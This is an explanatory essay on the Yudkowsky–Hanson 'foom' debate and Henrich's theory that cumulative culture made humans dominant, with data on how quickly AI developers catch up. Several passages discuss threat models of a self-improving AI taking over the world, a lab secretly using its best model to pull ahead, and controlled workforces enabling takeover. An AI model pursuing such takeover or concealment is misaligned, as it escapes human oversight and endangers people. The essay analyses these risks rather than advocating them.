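# Robin Hanson, Joseph Henrich and the argument that culture, not individual intelligence, made humans dominant

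## The argument from human dominance and the cultural reply

A common argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous compares humans with other apes. Humans are smarter than chimpanzees, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends on what humans choose to do, so an AI smarter than humans could gain the same power over humans. Critics accept that humans dominate the planet but attribute this mostly to culture rather than individual intelligence. By culture they mean knowledge that a great many people built up, shared and handed down. On this view, a machine that could out-think any one person would still have to contend with the combined knowledge of many people.

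Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed Yudkowsky's forecasts in 2008 on the blog they then shared. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard University, took no part in that exchange, but later critics of the AI argument took much of their case from his book on human evolution, *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

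### From chimpanzees to AI

Set out in steps, the inference is short:

1. Humans have much more intelligence than chimpanzees.
2. That difference is why humans control the fate of chimpanzees.
3. An AI could exceed human intelligence by a similar or larger margin.
4. So an AI could come to control the fate of humans.

The cultural reply disputes step 2. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay, *The Power of Intelligence*, attributes human dominance entirely to the brain. It describes the brain as three pounds of unimpressive-looking wet grey tissue and contrasts it with the teeth and claws of the predators that ruled five million years ago. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, were still using the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose opening chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*.

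Even without a theory of culture, step 2 has little support. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that humans are a sample of one. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which fairly often kill them, and they do not reshape their surroundings to suit themselves. Its writer, who called the post underinformed musing, knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it. Intelligence may bring control only past some threshold. If so, the human example shows that one threshold exists but is little evidence about whether there is another above it.

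Yudkowsky explained at greater length why humans crossed it. His essay *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), reprinted in the book of the debate as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, treated a mind as an "optimization process", meaning something that hits very small targets in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random would almost never make something that travels, so a process that reliably produces cars is powerful. Natural selection is such a process, since it produces cats and butterflies, and so is human thought.

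In this account, animal brains added little for most of history. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies, so nothing accumulates. Evolution supplied the designs for beehives and beaver dams, so neither animal could work out how to build the other's structure. Human brains, by contrast, could produce a very wide range of things, which grew more complex over time because people passed on skills through language and writing. A programmer can now design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design.

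So culture was already part of Yudkowsky's account, though he did not think it the main part. He granted that writing and science have been powerful enough to structure human history, but argued that they run on the same brain design that the first farmers had and do not change it. Because people don't notice the brain's work, they credit it to rules such as "test ideas by experiment", even though teaching chimpanzees that rule would achieve nothing. He added that no existing training in rationality can turn an arbitrarily chosen person into Einstein, and took this as a sign of how much difference a few minor genetic quirks of brain design make.

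The chimpanzee example shows that culture needs a brain able to absorb it, which nobody in the debate denies. It does not show that an even better brain, given the same culture, would gain proportionally more power. The Einstein example comes closer to supporting that claim, but Einstein had centuries of physics to build on, and his intelligence did not make him a ruler.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own code could, unlike humans with their fixed brains, rewrite the part that does the thinking. Each gain would help produce the next. A weak AI would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, but above some level of ability he expected growth unlike anything in Earth's history. To the objection that each further improvement might require exponentially more effort, he replied that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human line and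 had not needed exponentially more time for each increment. He also called all of this analogical reasoning, good at best for qualitative predictions.

Participants in the debate call such a rise *foom*, a fast, local process in which one AI improves itself until it far outstrips everyone else. In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) summarised the argument for foom before answering it. On this argument, a system that grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts, so a single computer with a large enough growth advantage might need only a few days to go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. This is a stronger claim than the comparison with chimpanzees, because someone can believe that greater intelligence brings power and still doubt that one machine would get there quickly and alone.

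Hanson based his doubts on two ideas from economics. The first was *growth modes*, long periods such as foraging, farming and industry in which the human economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. The second was the *spread of innovations*, in which an improvement passes from its inventor to rivals through copying, trade, communication or leaks.

### The cultural reply

The simplest form of the reply is that no human is clever enough to invent the skills and knowledge humans depend on, so cleverness alone cannot have made humans powerful. *Individual intelligence* is what one mind can work out without drawing on what it has learned from others. *Social learning* is acquiring skills or beliefs from other individuals rather than by one's own trial or reasoning. In *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, Yong (2012) reports that many animals also pick up skills from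 one another, and that many have traditions.

*Cumulative culture* is much rarer. It is learned knowledge that grows over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Yong's example is the car, which nobody can make from scratch without first inventing the wheel. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) found no convincing case of it in other species. They wrote that an animal tradition is either something a single animal can learn on its own or a mix of a few parts, each learned by a different animal.

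Boyd and colleagues were answering a rival theory from psychology, developed by Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. It holds that humans evolved an "improvisational intelligence", which lets them reason about cause and effect and so devise traps, weapons and poisons to suit their surroundings. Learning from others then makes the necessary information easier to get. Boyd and colleagues thought learning from others mattered far more than this. They thought the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they denied that this is enough to explain human success. Among other evidence, they pointed to well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for centuries.

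Other versions of the reply concede less to individual intelligence. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, attribute human brilliance to the sharing of information in communities and networks over generations, and explicitly not to innate brainpower. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that human mental capacities are not that different overall from a chimpanzee's, and that a human without the benefit of cultural evolution "isn't really much better". The reply requires only the weaker claim that individual human and chimpanzee minds differ too little to explain the difference in power between the two species. A person can hold this while agreeing that humans are individually smarter.

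The timing of humanity's rise supports the cultural reply. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, observes that human understanding grew gradually from the first humans onward, rather than leaping soon after the human and chimpanzee lines split, and sped up in recent centuries with science and mathematics, which makes it a product of culture as much as of biology. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that gave them much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. That date is too late, because by the chronology in Boyd and colleagues, people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, far beyond the range of any other ape. Even so, the later rise in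 power is enormous and hard to explain by changes in the brain.

The 2011 paper is limited as a reply to Yudkowsky because it addresses why humans can live in almost every habitat on land, while the AI argument concerns control over others. The same body of knowledge may well explain both, but showing that the Inuit needed inherited know-how to survive the Arctic does not show what decides a contest between two species, or between people and machines.

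### What the two sides share

Both sides of this dispute give weight to both brains and culture. Yudkowsky, as described above, credits accumulated skills with much of what humans have made. Henrich holds that the growth of human brains mattered, and he explains that growth by *gene-culture coevolution*, a feedback in which accumulated culture favours genes for better learning, which in turn allows more culture.

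The same process also shaped the human body. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) quotes Henrich on cooking, which people learn from one another and which partly digests food before it is eaten. Humans have short colons and much smaller stomachs than expected for primates of their size. Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* reverses the usual order of events, saying that culture gave humans their large brains and intelligence. In a feedback loop, though, culture and intelligence drive each other, so neither order is a complete explanation.

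Henrich's other central idea is the *collective brain*, a population whose size and connections determine how fast it innovates and how much know-how it keeps. Individual ability matters here too, since the members have to be able to learn from one another.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. In describing the standard explanation of human dominance, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) counts cumulative cultural learning as part of general intelligence, along with abstract thought, causal reasoning and language. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which is prediction and steering (bringing about chosen outcomes). *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to their book, counts a stock market as doing some of this work because it predicts short-term share prices better than almost any person can.

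Under definitions this wide, "intelligence made humans dominant" and "culture made humans dominant" can both be true. But if the intelligence that gave humans their power belongs to whole societies, then step 3 requires an AI to surpass the pooled ability of a civilisation, not just the cleverest person. An argument that begins with this wide sense of "intelligence" and ends with a machine that only surpasses individuals uses the word in two different senses.

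### Three questions

Much of the debate runs together questions that need separate answers:

- What made cumulative culture possible in the human line?
- Once it existed, what gave humans their power?
- Do the limits on human culture also apply to AI?

The cultural reply best explains why humans today are so much more powerful than early humans. The brains of a forager of 40,000 years ago and a present-day engineer differ little, so nearly all of the difference in what they can do must come from what other people have taught them. But a biological difference explains why humans could build up a culture when chimpanzees could not. A human child and a chimpanzee raised in the same house are exposed to the same culture, and the child takes in vastly more of it, so the difference must lie in the learner. Human dominance required both this biological difference and accumulated culture, so it makes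 little sense to ask which was the real cause.

Even if culture fully explains human power, how cumulative culture began remains an open question. Hanson addressed this question in the AI Impacts interview. He suggested that humans had passed a threshold through modest improvements in watching others, mapping what others did onto their own actions, and controlling fine movements, and that language was also important. He saw no sign of a new brain architecture.

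Interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich* (2025), Henrich discussed why most lineages never evolve brains built for learning from others. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and where nobody knows much worth copying, an animal does better to use it for solving problems itself. Large groups, free hands and a more changeable climate may have allowed human ancestors to overcome this obstacle.

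Both sides can cite modest changes of this sort in their favor. Hanson takes them as evidence that there was no single grand improvement in the mind for AI researchers to rediscover. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that a modest change in the brain had enormous consequences in a very short time by evolutionary standards, which is roughly what they fear from machines. We cannot tell which interpretation is right from a single crossing of one threshold. It would help to know whether there are further thresholds beyond the ability to accumulate knowledge, or only differences in how fast a species accumulates it.

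An account of human history also does not show what limits AI. Human culture grew under particular conditions: people die, learn slowly, and cannot redesign their own brains. *The Selfish Machine* follows Henrich in crediting human dominance to collective intelligence, but also calls it foolish to suppose that nothing could surpass human intelligence, since evolution left the brain with severe limits on computing power, speed and memory. These claims are compatible. A group of AIs that copied and pooled what they learned might be a larger collective brain than humanity's, and the cultural account would then explain the danger from AI rather than rule it out.

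A person could just as consistently credit human dominance entirely to individual intelligence and still reject foom, by arguing that no single AI project could keep its improvements from its rivals long enough to pull ahead. Hanson based most of his 2008 case on that argument.

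## Hanson's argument that innovations spread among rivals

Hanson thought the world economy might, within a century, begin to double every few weeks, and he agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear in that time. But he doubted that one machine or one team would collect the gains. In *Setting the Stage*, a post in the book of their debate, he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

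### How growth has sped up

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, Hanson (1998) fitted a sequence of exponential curves, each with its own doubling time, to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so the early estimates are based on population. Until recently most people lived close to subsistence, so a more productive economy mainly led to more people.

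He joined each curve to the next with a standard formula from economics:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the output of the old and new ways of living, and a controls how abruptly the new one takes over, from slowly when a is close to zero to sharply when it is large. When a is 1, the two outputs are added together. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, a far more gradual change, because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

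| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The row for brains tracks brain size, not an economy, and Hanson included it for comparison. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson put the speed-ups at 150 to 300 times. The 1998 model implied that another speed-up of this size would lead to an economy that doubled every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

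The speed-ups may be less similar than they look in the table. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is the model's projection for after the change to industry is complete. The actual doubling time when Hanson wrote was about 15 years, which makes industry only about 60 times faster than farming. He also tried adding the exponentials together, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. This sum gave doubling times of 860 years for farming and 15 for industry, with a 58-year mode in between that he found hard to interpret.

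The foraging figure comes from very little data. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson calculated that about 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million people in 2 million years, so the population doubled every quarter of a million years if growth was fairly steady. The 1998 paper has a single estimate between those two points. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on this era "pretty poor", but argued that newer findings fitted his picture of smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago better than the rival idea of a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had published his own model, doubted that elaborate mathematics on such bad data gave more insight than verbal debate. Growth clearly sped up enormously more than once,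 but it is much less clear whether it did so by the same factor each time.

### Whether new minds caused the biggest changes

Hanson used this pattern against Yudkowsky in June 2008, in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. He read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by how deeply they change the process that produces other innovations. Natural selection, human brains with culture and a full AI rank highest, followed by changes that improve an existing process, such as sex, writing and science, and then by ordinary inventions. If the ranking were right, the arrival of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. Hanson found that the three increases were similar in size.

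He also disputed the causes. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. He thought people took up farming once they had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He guessed that industry arose from networks of science-like specialists, which could form only when the economy was large and dense enough. The 1998 paper contains weak support for this guess. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, which is close to the doubling time of the modern economy and far shorter than that of the economy in 1750.

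Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was over-interpreting him. In *Observing Optimization* he said that he cared about how fast useful information accumulates, which population and output may not track. His example was a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. It would replace the old kind, but a fixed supply of prey would then support fewer wolves. Farming mattered to him mainly for what it led to, such as professional specialists and writing.

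Hanson asked in return why anyone should expect a future change in the thinking process to speed up growth if past changes had not. Yudkowsky could not easily cite the rise of humans as a sign of explosive growth to come while setting aside the growth record as a poor measure. But the similar speed-ups at each stage in Hanson's comparison do not show that brains were only one cause among several. Farmers and factory owners already had human brains, and farming and industry may have been impossible without them.

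Yudkowsky also argued in *The Weak Inside View* that all the data on human progress come from brains running at the same speed, so a trend drawn from those data may not hold for engineers who think a million times faster. Hanson replied that he saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the old pattern would not continue.

### Many small insights

The growth record covers the whole economy, so it doesn't show who gets ahead within it. To address this, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using each to improve the others. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan could work.

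The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson thought Engelbart's position was about as favourable to an UberTool plan as anyone could ask for, though Engelbart never claimed he would take over the world. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

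In *Friendly Teams* Hanson argued that a few key ideas would not have been enough for Engelbart to succeed. He doubted that it would have helped Engelbart much to travel forward in time and see modern software. Tools also need "thousands of small insights", he wrote, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He granted that small teams had sometimes gained power suddenly, but could not recall one that did so by having its tools improve one another.

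Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He said the two differ in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. A mouse makes a programmer slightly faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

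Engelbart's failed project is a single case and can't settle a general claim about innovation, but it does show that having the right big ideas early can bring very little power. It is weaker evidence about a machine that does the research itself, since Engelbart's tools left nearly all of the thinking to his staff. An isolated AI would face the same obstacle as Engelbart if the thousands of small insights require many users trying things out in the world, but not if it can produce most of them by its own work.

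### Copying between rivals

Even a team that makes a great discovery gains little over rivals who can copy it quickly. In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens when a design depends on a few crucial choices, or when one victory makes the next easier. It narrows when firms need one another's products, share standards or can find out what the others are doing. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry were much less lopsided. He attributed the difference mainly to information spreading more easily over time.

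The June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity* gives the industrial revolution as an example. Britain began it but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained substantially over outsiders. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". The example is less comforting for anyone outside the group that does the copying, because although neighbours who could adopt British methods did well, many peoples who could not came under European rule.

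Yudkowsky made a similar point in November 2008 in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue set before humans existed. A believer correctly predicts that hominids will race ahead by building on one another's ideas. A sceptic replies that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with hominids and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, he says, hominids would still gain from trading with them under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing every good.

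In the comments Hanson explained that chimpanzees didn't get the innovations humans did because useful genetic information hardly crosses the boundary between species. Once protohumans "stumbled on key brain innovations", they had little way to pass them to chimpanzees, so the innovations could spread only as humans themselves spread. Humans, by contrast, imitate and talk to one another. Differences of language and culture slow the spread of innovations among them, but enough still gets through to limit what the first to have an innovation can gain. Hanson asked what barrier would stop innovations from continuing to spread this way.

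Yudkowsky thought the barrier was obvious. He expected an AI to advance mostly by rewriting its own brainware, meaning the design of its mind, and a human cannot install an improved cortical algorithm or faster neurons. Even if AIs traded such improvements among themselves, people could not use them. Hanson then asked why, in a society like ours with one or more AIs, an innovation that one AI discovered would not soon spread to the others, and why an unfriendly AI would not use it to trade rather than make war.

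The two men were partly answering different worries. If AIs can copy one another's brainware, no single AI need pull far ahead of the rest, which is a good reply to foom. But this copying would give humans no share in the improvement. They would be left behind in brainware, as chimpanzees were, though trade, law or common interests might still protect them.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, doubted that property and trade would be enough. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* he considered Hanson's scenario, in which many producers run computer copies of human brains as workers. Competition would drive wages down to subsistence, and owners would switch off whole groups of workers whenever better ones appeared. Shulman expected the workers to fight back. Owners could keep their wealth only if they could reliably control the workers, and anyone with that much control could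 use an obedient workforce to take over the world. His objection applies even if no innovation stays secret for long.

### When culture became the explanation

In 2008, Hanson did not deny that brains mattered. In his comment about protohumans, he assumed that brain innovations gave them their lead. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* he wrote that he did not know enough about the first humans to comment on what caused their rise. In the 1998 paper, too, the human economy had to wait for "a land-based animal with hands and a human-sized brain". The claim that humans owe their position to culture instead of individual intelligence goes further than any of these statements.

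*How Plastic Are Values?*, Hanson's 2015 review of Henrich's book, draws a lesson about values and does not make that claim about AI either. Hanson wrote that he had learned more from the book than from the last dozen he had read. He noted that people learn to enjoy chili peppers, although the chemical that makes them burn evolved to deter mammals. He inferred that future people could come to like much that seems unpleasant now, and that we should worry less about whether they will be happy.

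By 2019, when Hanson gave the AI Impacts interview, culture was central to his account. In his recent writing, he treats culture more as a source of trouble. Most of his posts from September and October 2026 are about morality and what he calls cultural drift, including one titled *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*.

Hanson's argument that innovations spread among rivals does not depend on the later claim that culture made humans dominant. Someone who thinks that better brains alone made humans dominant can still accept that rivals copy one another and that copying keeps leaders from getting far ahead. Even if culture was responsible, AI developers might still be able to keep secrets.

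### How quickly AI developers catch up

In the same interview, Hanson said that 2019 was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more later. We now have more evidence of how fast advances spread between developers. Much of it concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest models are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service.

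For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Several flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind when they came out, including DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days). Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

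Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer delays. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, and found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The gap is wider in hacking and other cyber skills, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

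On the whole these results favour Hanson, since each measurement puts the recent lag at less than a year. An open-weight release also passes on a complete working mind, which no human can do for another. However, catching up does not always mean copying. A follower may have found the same method independently, worked from published research or trained on the leader's outputs, and the figures do not distinguish between these routes. All three limit a leader's advantage, but only some would remain open if the leader stopped publishing and selling access.

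Withheld models are a more serious problem for the claim. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers of open-weight models may also hold back stronger versions, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. A laboratory that used its best model mainly to speed up its own research would be following the UberTool plan, and comparisons of released products would not show its progress.

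In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both withheld their methods. Hanson would expect two rivals to make such findings at about the same time, though this case shows only that these two are close to each other in ability. Mowshowitz (2026) gave a reason to welcome the secrecy in *AI #197*, his weekly newsletter, writing that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. The rapid spread that keeps one developer from dominating also gives more people access to dangerous abilities.

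A three-month delay matters more the faster the economy grows. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a competitor three months behind is about 1% smaller. If Hanson's next growth mode arrived, the economy would double about every two weeks. Three months would then be about six doublings, and a leader that kept such a head start would be about 60 times the size of its nearest rival. Hanson's conclusion would hold only if copying sped up about as much as growth. Copying has sped up before, from neighbouring farmers sharing seeds and tools to scientific journals and downloads, but people did the copying each time. They would have to keep pace with the faster growth or leave the work to machines.

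## How Henrich explains human success, and how good the evidence is

Henrich's argument concerns know-how that passes from one generation to the next, whereas Hanson's concerns improvements that pass between living rivals. *Social Evolution and the Collective Brain*, Laland and Rendell's (2017) review of Henrich's book, says he set out to explain why humans flourish in nearly every environment on land despite being physically weak and having fragile digestions. Without specific guidance, they usually don't even know how to remove the poisons from their food.

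### Copying without understanding

Henrich's explanation begins with whom people copy. A young hunter usually cannot tell which habits make another man a good hunter, but he can see who brings home the most meat and whom others respect. He therefore copies many habits at once from successful and prestigious people.

Boyd and colleagues illustrate this with a bow. An Inuit boy notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own, and he copies its thickness, its taper and the way its sinew is plaited, although only the plaiting makes a difference. The useful change spreads, and the useless ones copied with it do little harm. Someone who combines the best bow maker's design with the plaiting used by the best hunter in the next community may make a better bow than anyone had before, without inventing anything.

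Children seem to learn in this way. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box using some necessary steps and some plainly unnecessary ones. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones and so open the box more efficiently. Copying everything helps when a learner cannot see which steps matter.

Bitter cassava, a root crop that releases cyanide, is such a case. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide causes harm over years. A clever cook who only boiled the roots would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century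 without the method, and chronic poisoning is still a problem in Africa.

Cassava shows that people can benefit from a practice without knowing why it works, but not how the practice arose, because nobody recorded who first washed the pulp or why. Boyd and colleagues describe the recorded origin of one Inuit invention, the keel that steadies a kayak while the hunter aims a gun. They report that in 1824 a respected Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, fixed a board to his kayak's stern in imitation of European ships' rudders. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied it anyway. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Deliberate experiment, imitation and luck all contributed to the keel.

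### The start-up problem

Copying does not by itself make a species more successful. Boyd and colleagues explain why with a simple evolutionary model. When copiers are rare, they get good information without the effort of working it out, so they multiply. As their numbers grow, more of them copy other copiers, and in a changing environment more of what they copy is out of date. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than individuals who learn for themselves. By then the average member of the population is no better off than before anyone copied.

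Boyd and colleagues give three ways out of this trap. Individuals can save copying for problems that are hard to solve alone, make small improvements to what they copy, or choose the most successful teachers. But the second and third help little when nobody knows much yet, which is the start-up problem Henrich discussed with Patel.

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated the evolution of large brains and cumulative culture. When the simulated animals already relied on social learning, both evolved under a wide range of conditions, provided that copying was more than 85% accurate. When the animals began by learning alone, which is more plausible, copying had to be nearly 100% accurate. The researchers deliberately made conditions hard for social learning, so the exact figures mean little, but the simulation helps explain why cumulative culture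 is rare.

Once a species gets past this point, Henrich expects gene-culture coevolution to become the main driver of its evolution, because growing know-how favours better learners. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that natural selection added about 56 billion neurons to the human brain over two million years for learning from others and teaching them, rather than for solving problems individually. This is hard to test because a brain that is better at learning from others is probably also better at solving problems, and fossil skulls do not show which ability natural selection favoured.

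### A model of skill in a population

Henrich (2004) put part of this account into mathematical form in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. His model follows one skill, such as making nets, in a population of N learners who all try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, most commonly by an amount α, the copying loss. Results vary by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment.

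Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average is 0.577β above its peak, and the best of N people is expected to be β ln N above the average. In each generation, then, the average gains β ln N because everyone copies the best person, loses α in the copying, and gets back 0.577β from the long tail:

average change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

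Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). When α/β is 7, the threshold is about 615 learners. The table shows how three skills change, in units of β per generation, when a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000.

| α/β | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 615 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | about 1,675 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
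| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

After the population falls, the easiest skill keeps improving, but more slowly, while the middle one begins to decay. So a shrinking population can lose its harder skills while still refining its simpler ones. But population size matters only through its logarithm. Doubling the number of learners raises the change in skill per generation by just 0.69β, and reducing the copying loss by 0.69β would have the same effect.

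Small improvements in copying accuracy can have large effects over time. If each learner in a chain has a 90% chance of copying a technique correctly, the first failure comes at the tenth copy on average. With a 95% chance, it comes at the twentieth, which gives people twice as long to improve the technique or combine it with another.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a simulation to compare the effect of losing techniques with the effects of different kinds of innovation. Each group began with two of ten possible basic techniques. At each of 5,000 steps, a group invented another basic technique, combined two techniques, modified one or lost one. The rate of loss, which stood in for poor copying, explained 75% of the variation in how cumulative the culture became. Combination, taken separately, explained 30%, and inventing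 new basic techniques had no significant effect.

Because every step in the model adds or removes one technique, it is unsurprising that culture built up only when losses made up no more than half of all steps. In a second version, where the rates varied independently, loss still mattered most. But neither version allowed an inventor to produce a complex and useful technique in one go, so the result is poor evidence against the importance of genius. Lewis and Laland also noted that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, add that exact copying can fail when conditions vary, and that copying combined with trial and error may be more reliable. If so, accurate transmission depends partly on what learners work out for themselves.

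### Tasmania and the size of populations

Henrich designed the 2004 model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. From that number, Henrich estimated that a typical skill had 800 to 1,000 learners. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared from Tasmanian sites by 3,800 years ago, and bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago.

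Henrich compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, to test whether Tasmania's cold, wet climate had made complex tools unnecessary. The climate in Tierra del Fuego was similar but colder, and people there also hunted seals and birds. They had nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

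Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected this explanation. They argued that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Henrich's longer list consists of things they had "likely lost, or never developed", and a fall in population cannot explain the absence of things they never developed. Henrich's model also predicts that the hardest skills decay first. But bone points were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, and Tasmanians went on making baskets, canoes and certain stone tools that required more skill.

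The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude rafts that women pulled along as they swam. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depends on Tasmania, and they left discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper. But the objection about bone points is serious, because it concerns what the model was built to explain.

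Henrich and colleagues defended the model itself more successfully. Vaesen and colleagues had objected that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best person available, and that population size has no effect if they learn only from parents. Henrich had already considered this in 2004. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p, so change is slower but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero. The model also depends on the Gumbel curve less than it seems to, because with an ordinary bell curve the best of N learners still improves as N grows, only more slowly.

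Comparisons between real societies are less favourable to Henrich. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of food shortage. Two of the eight found that larger populations had more complex tools, and both results came from societies that produce food. Collard, one of the critics, had himself found such a link in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), which reported richer and more complex toolkits in the larger of 40 farming and herding groups. But larger societies also have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can master harder techniques whatever the size of the population.

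Henrich and colleagues replied that census figures are the wrong measure, since the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including people in neighbouring groups. That is a fair reading of the 2004 paper, where N already means this. It also makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure contact between groups, because they can blame any failed prediction on uncounted contacts.

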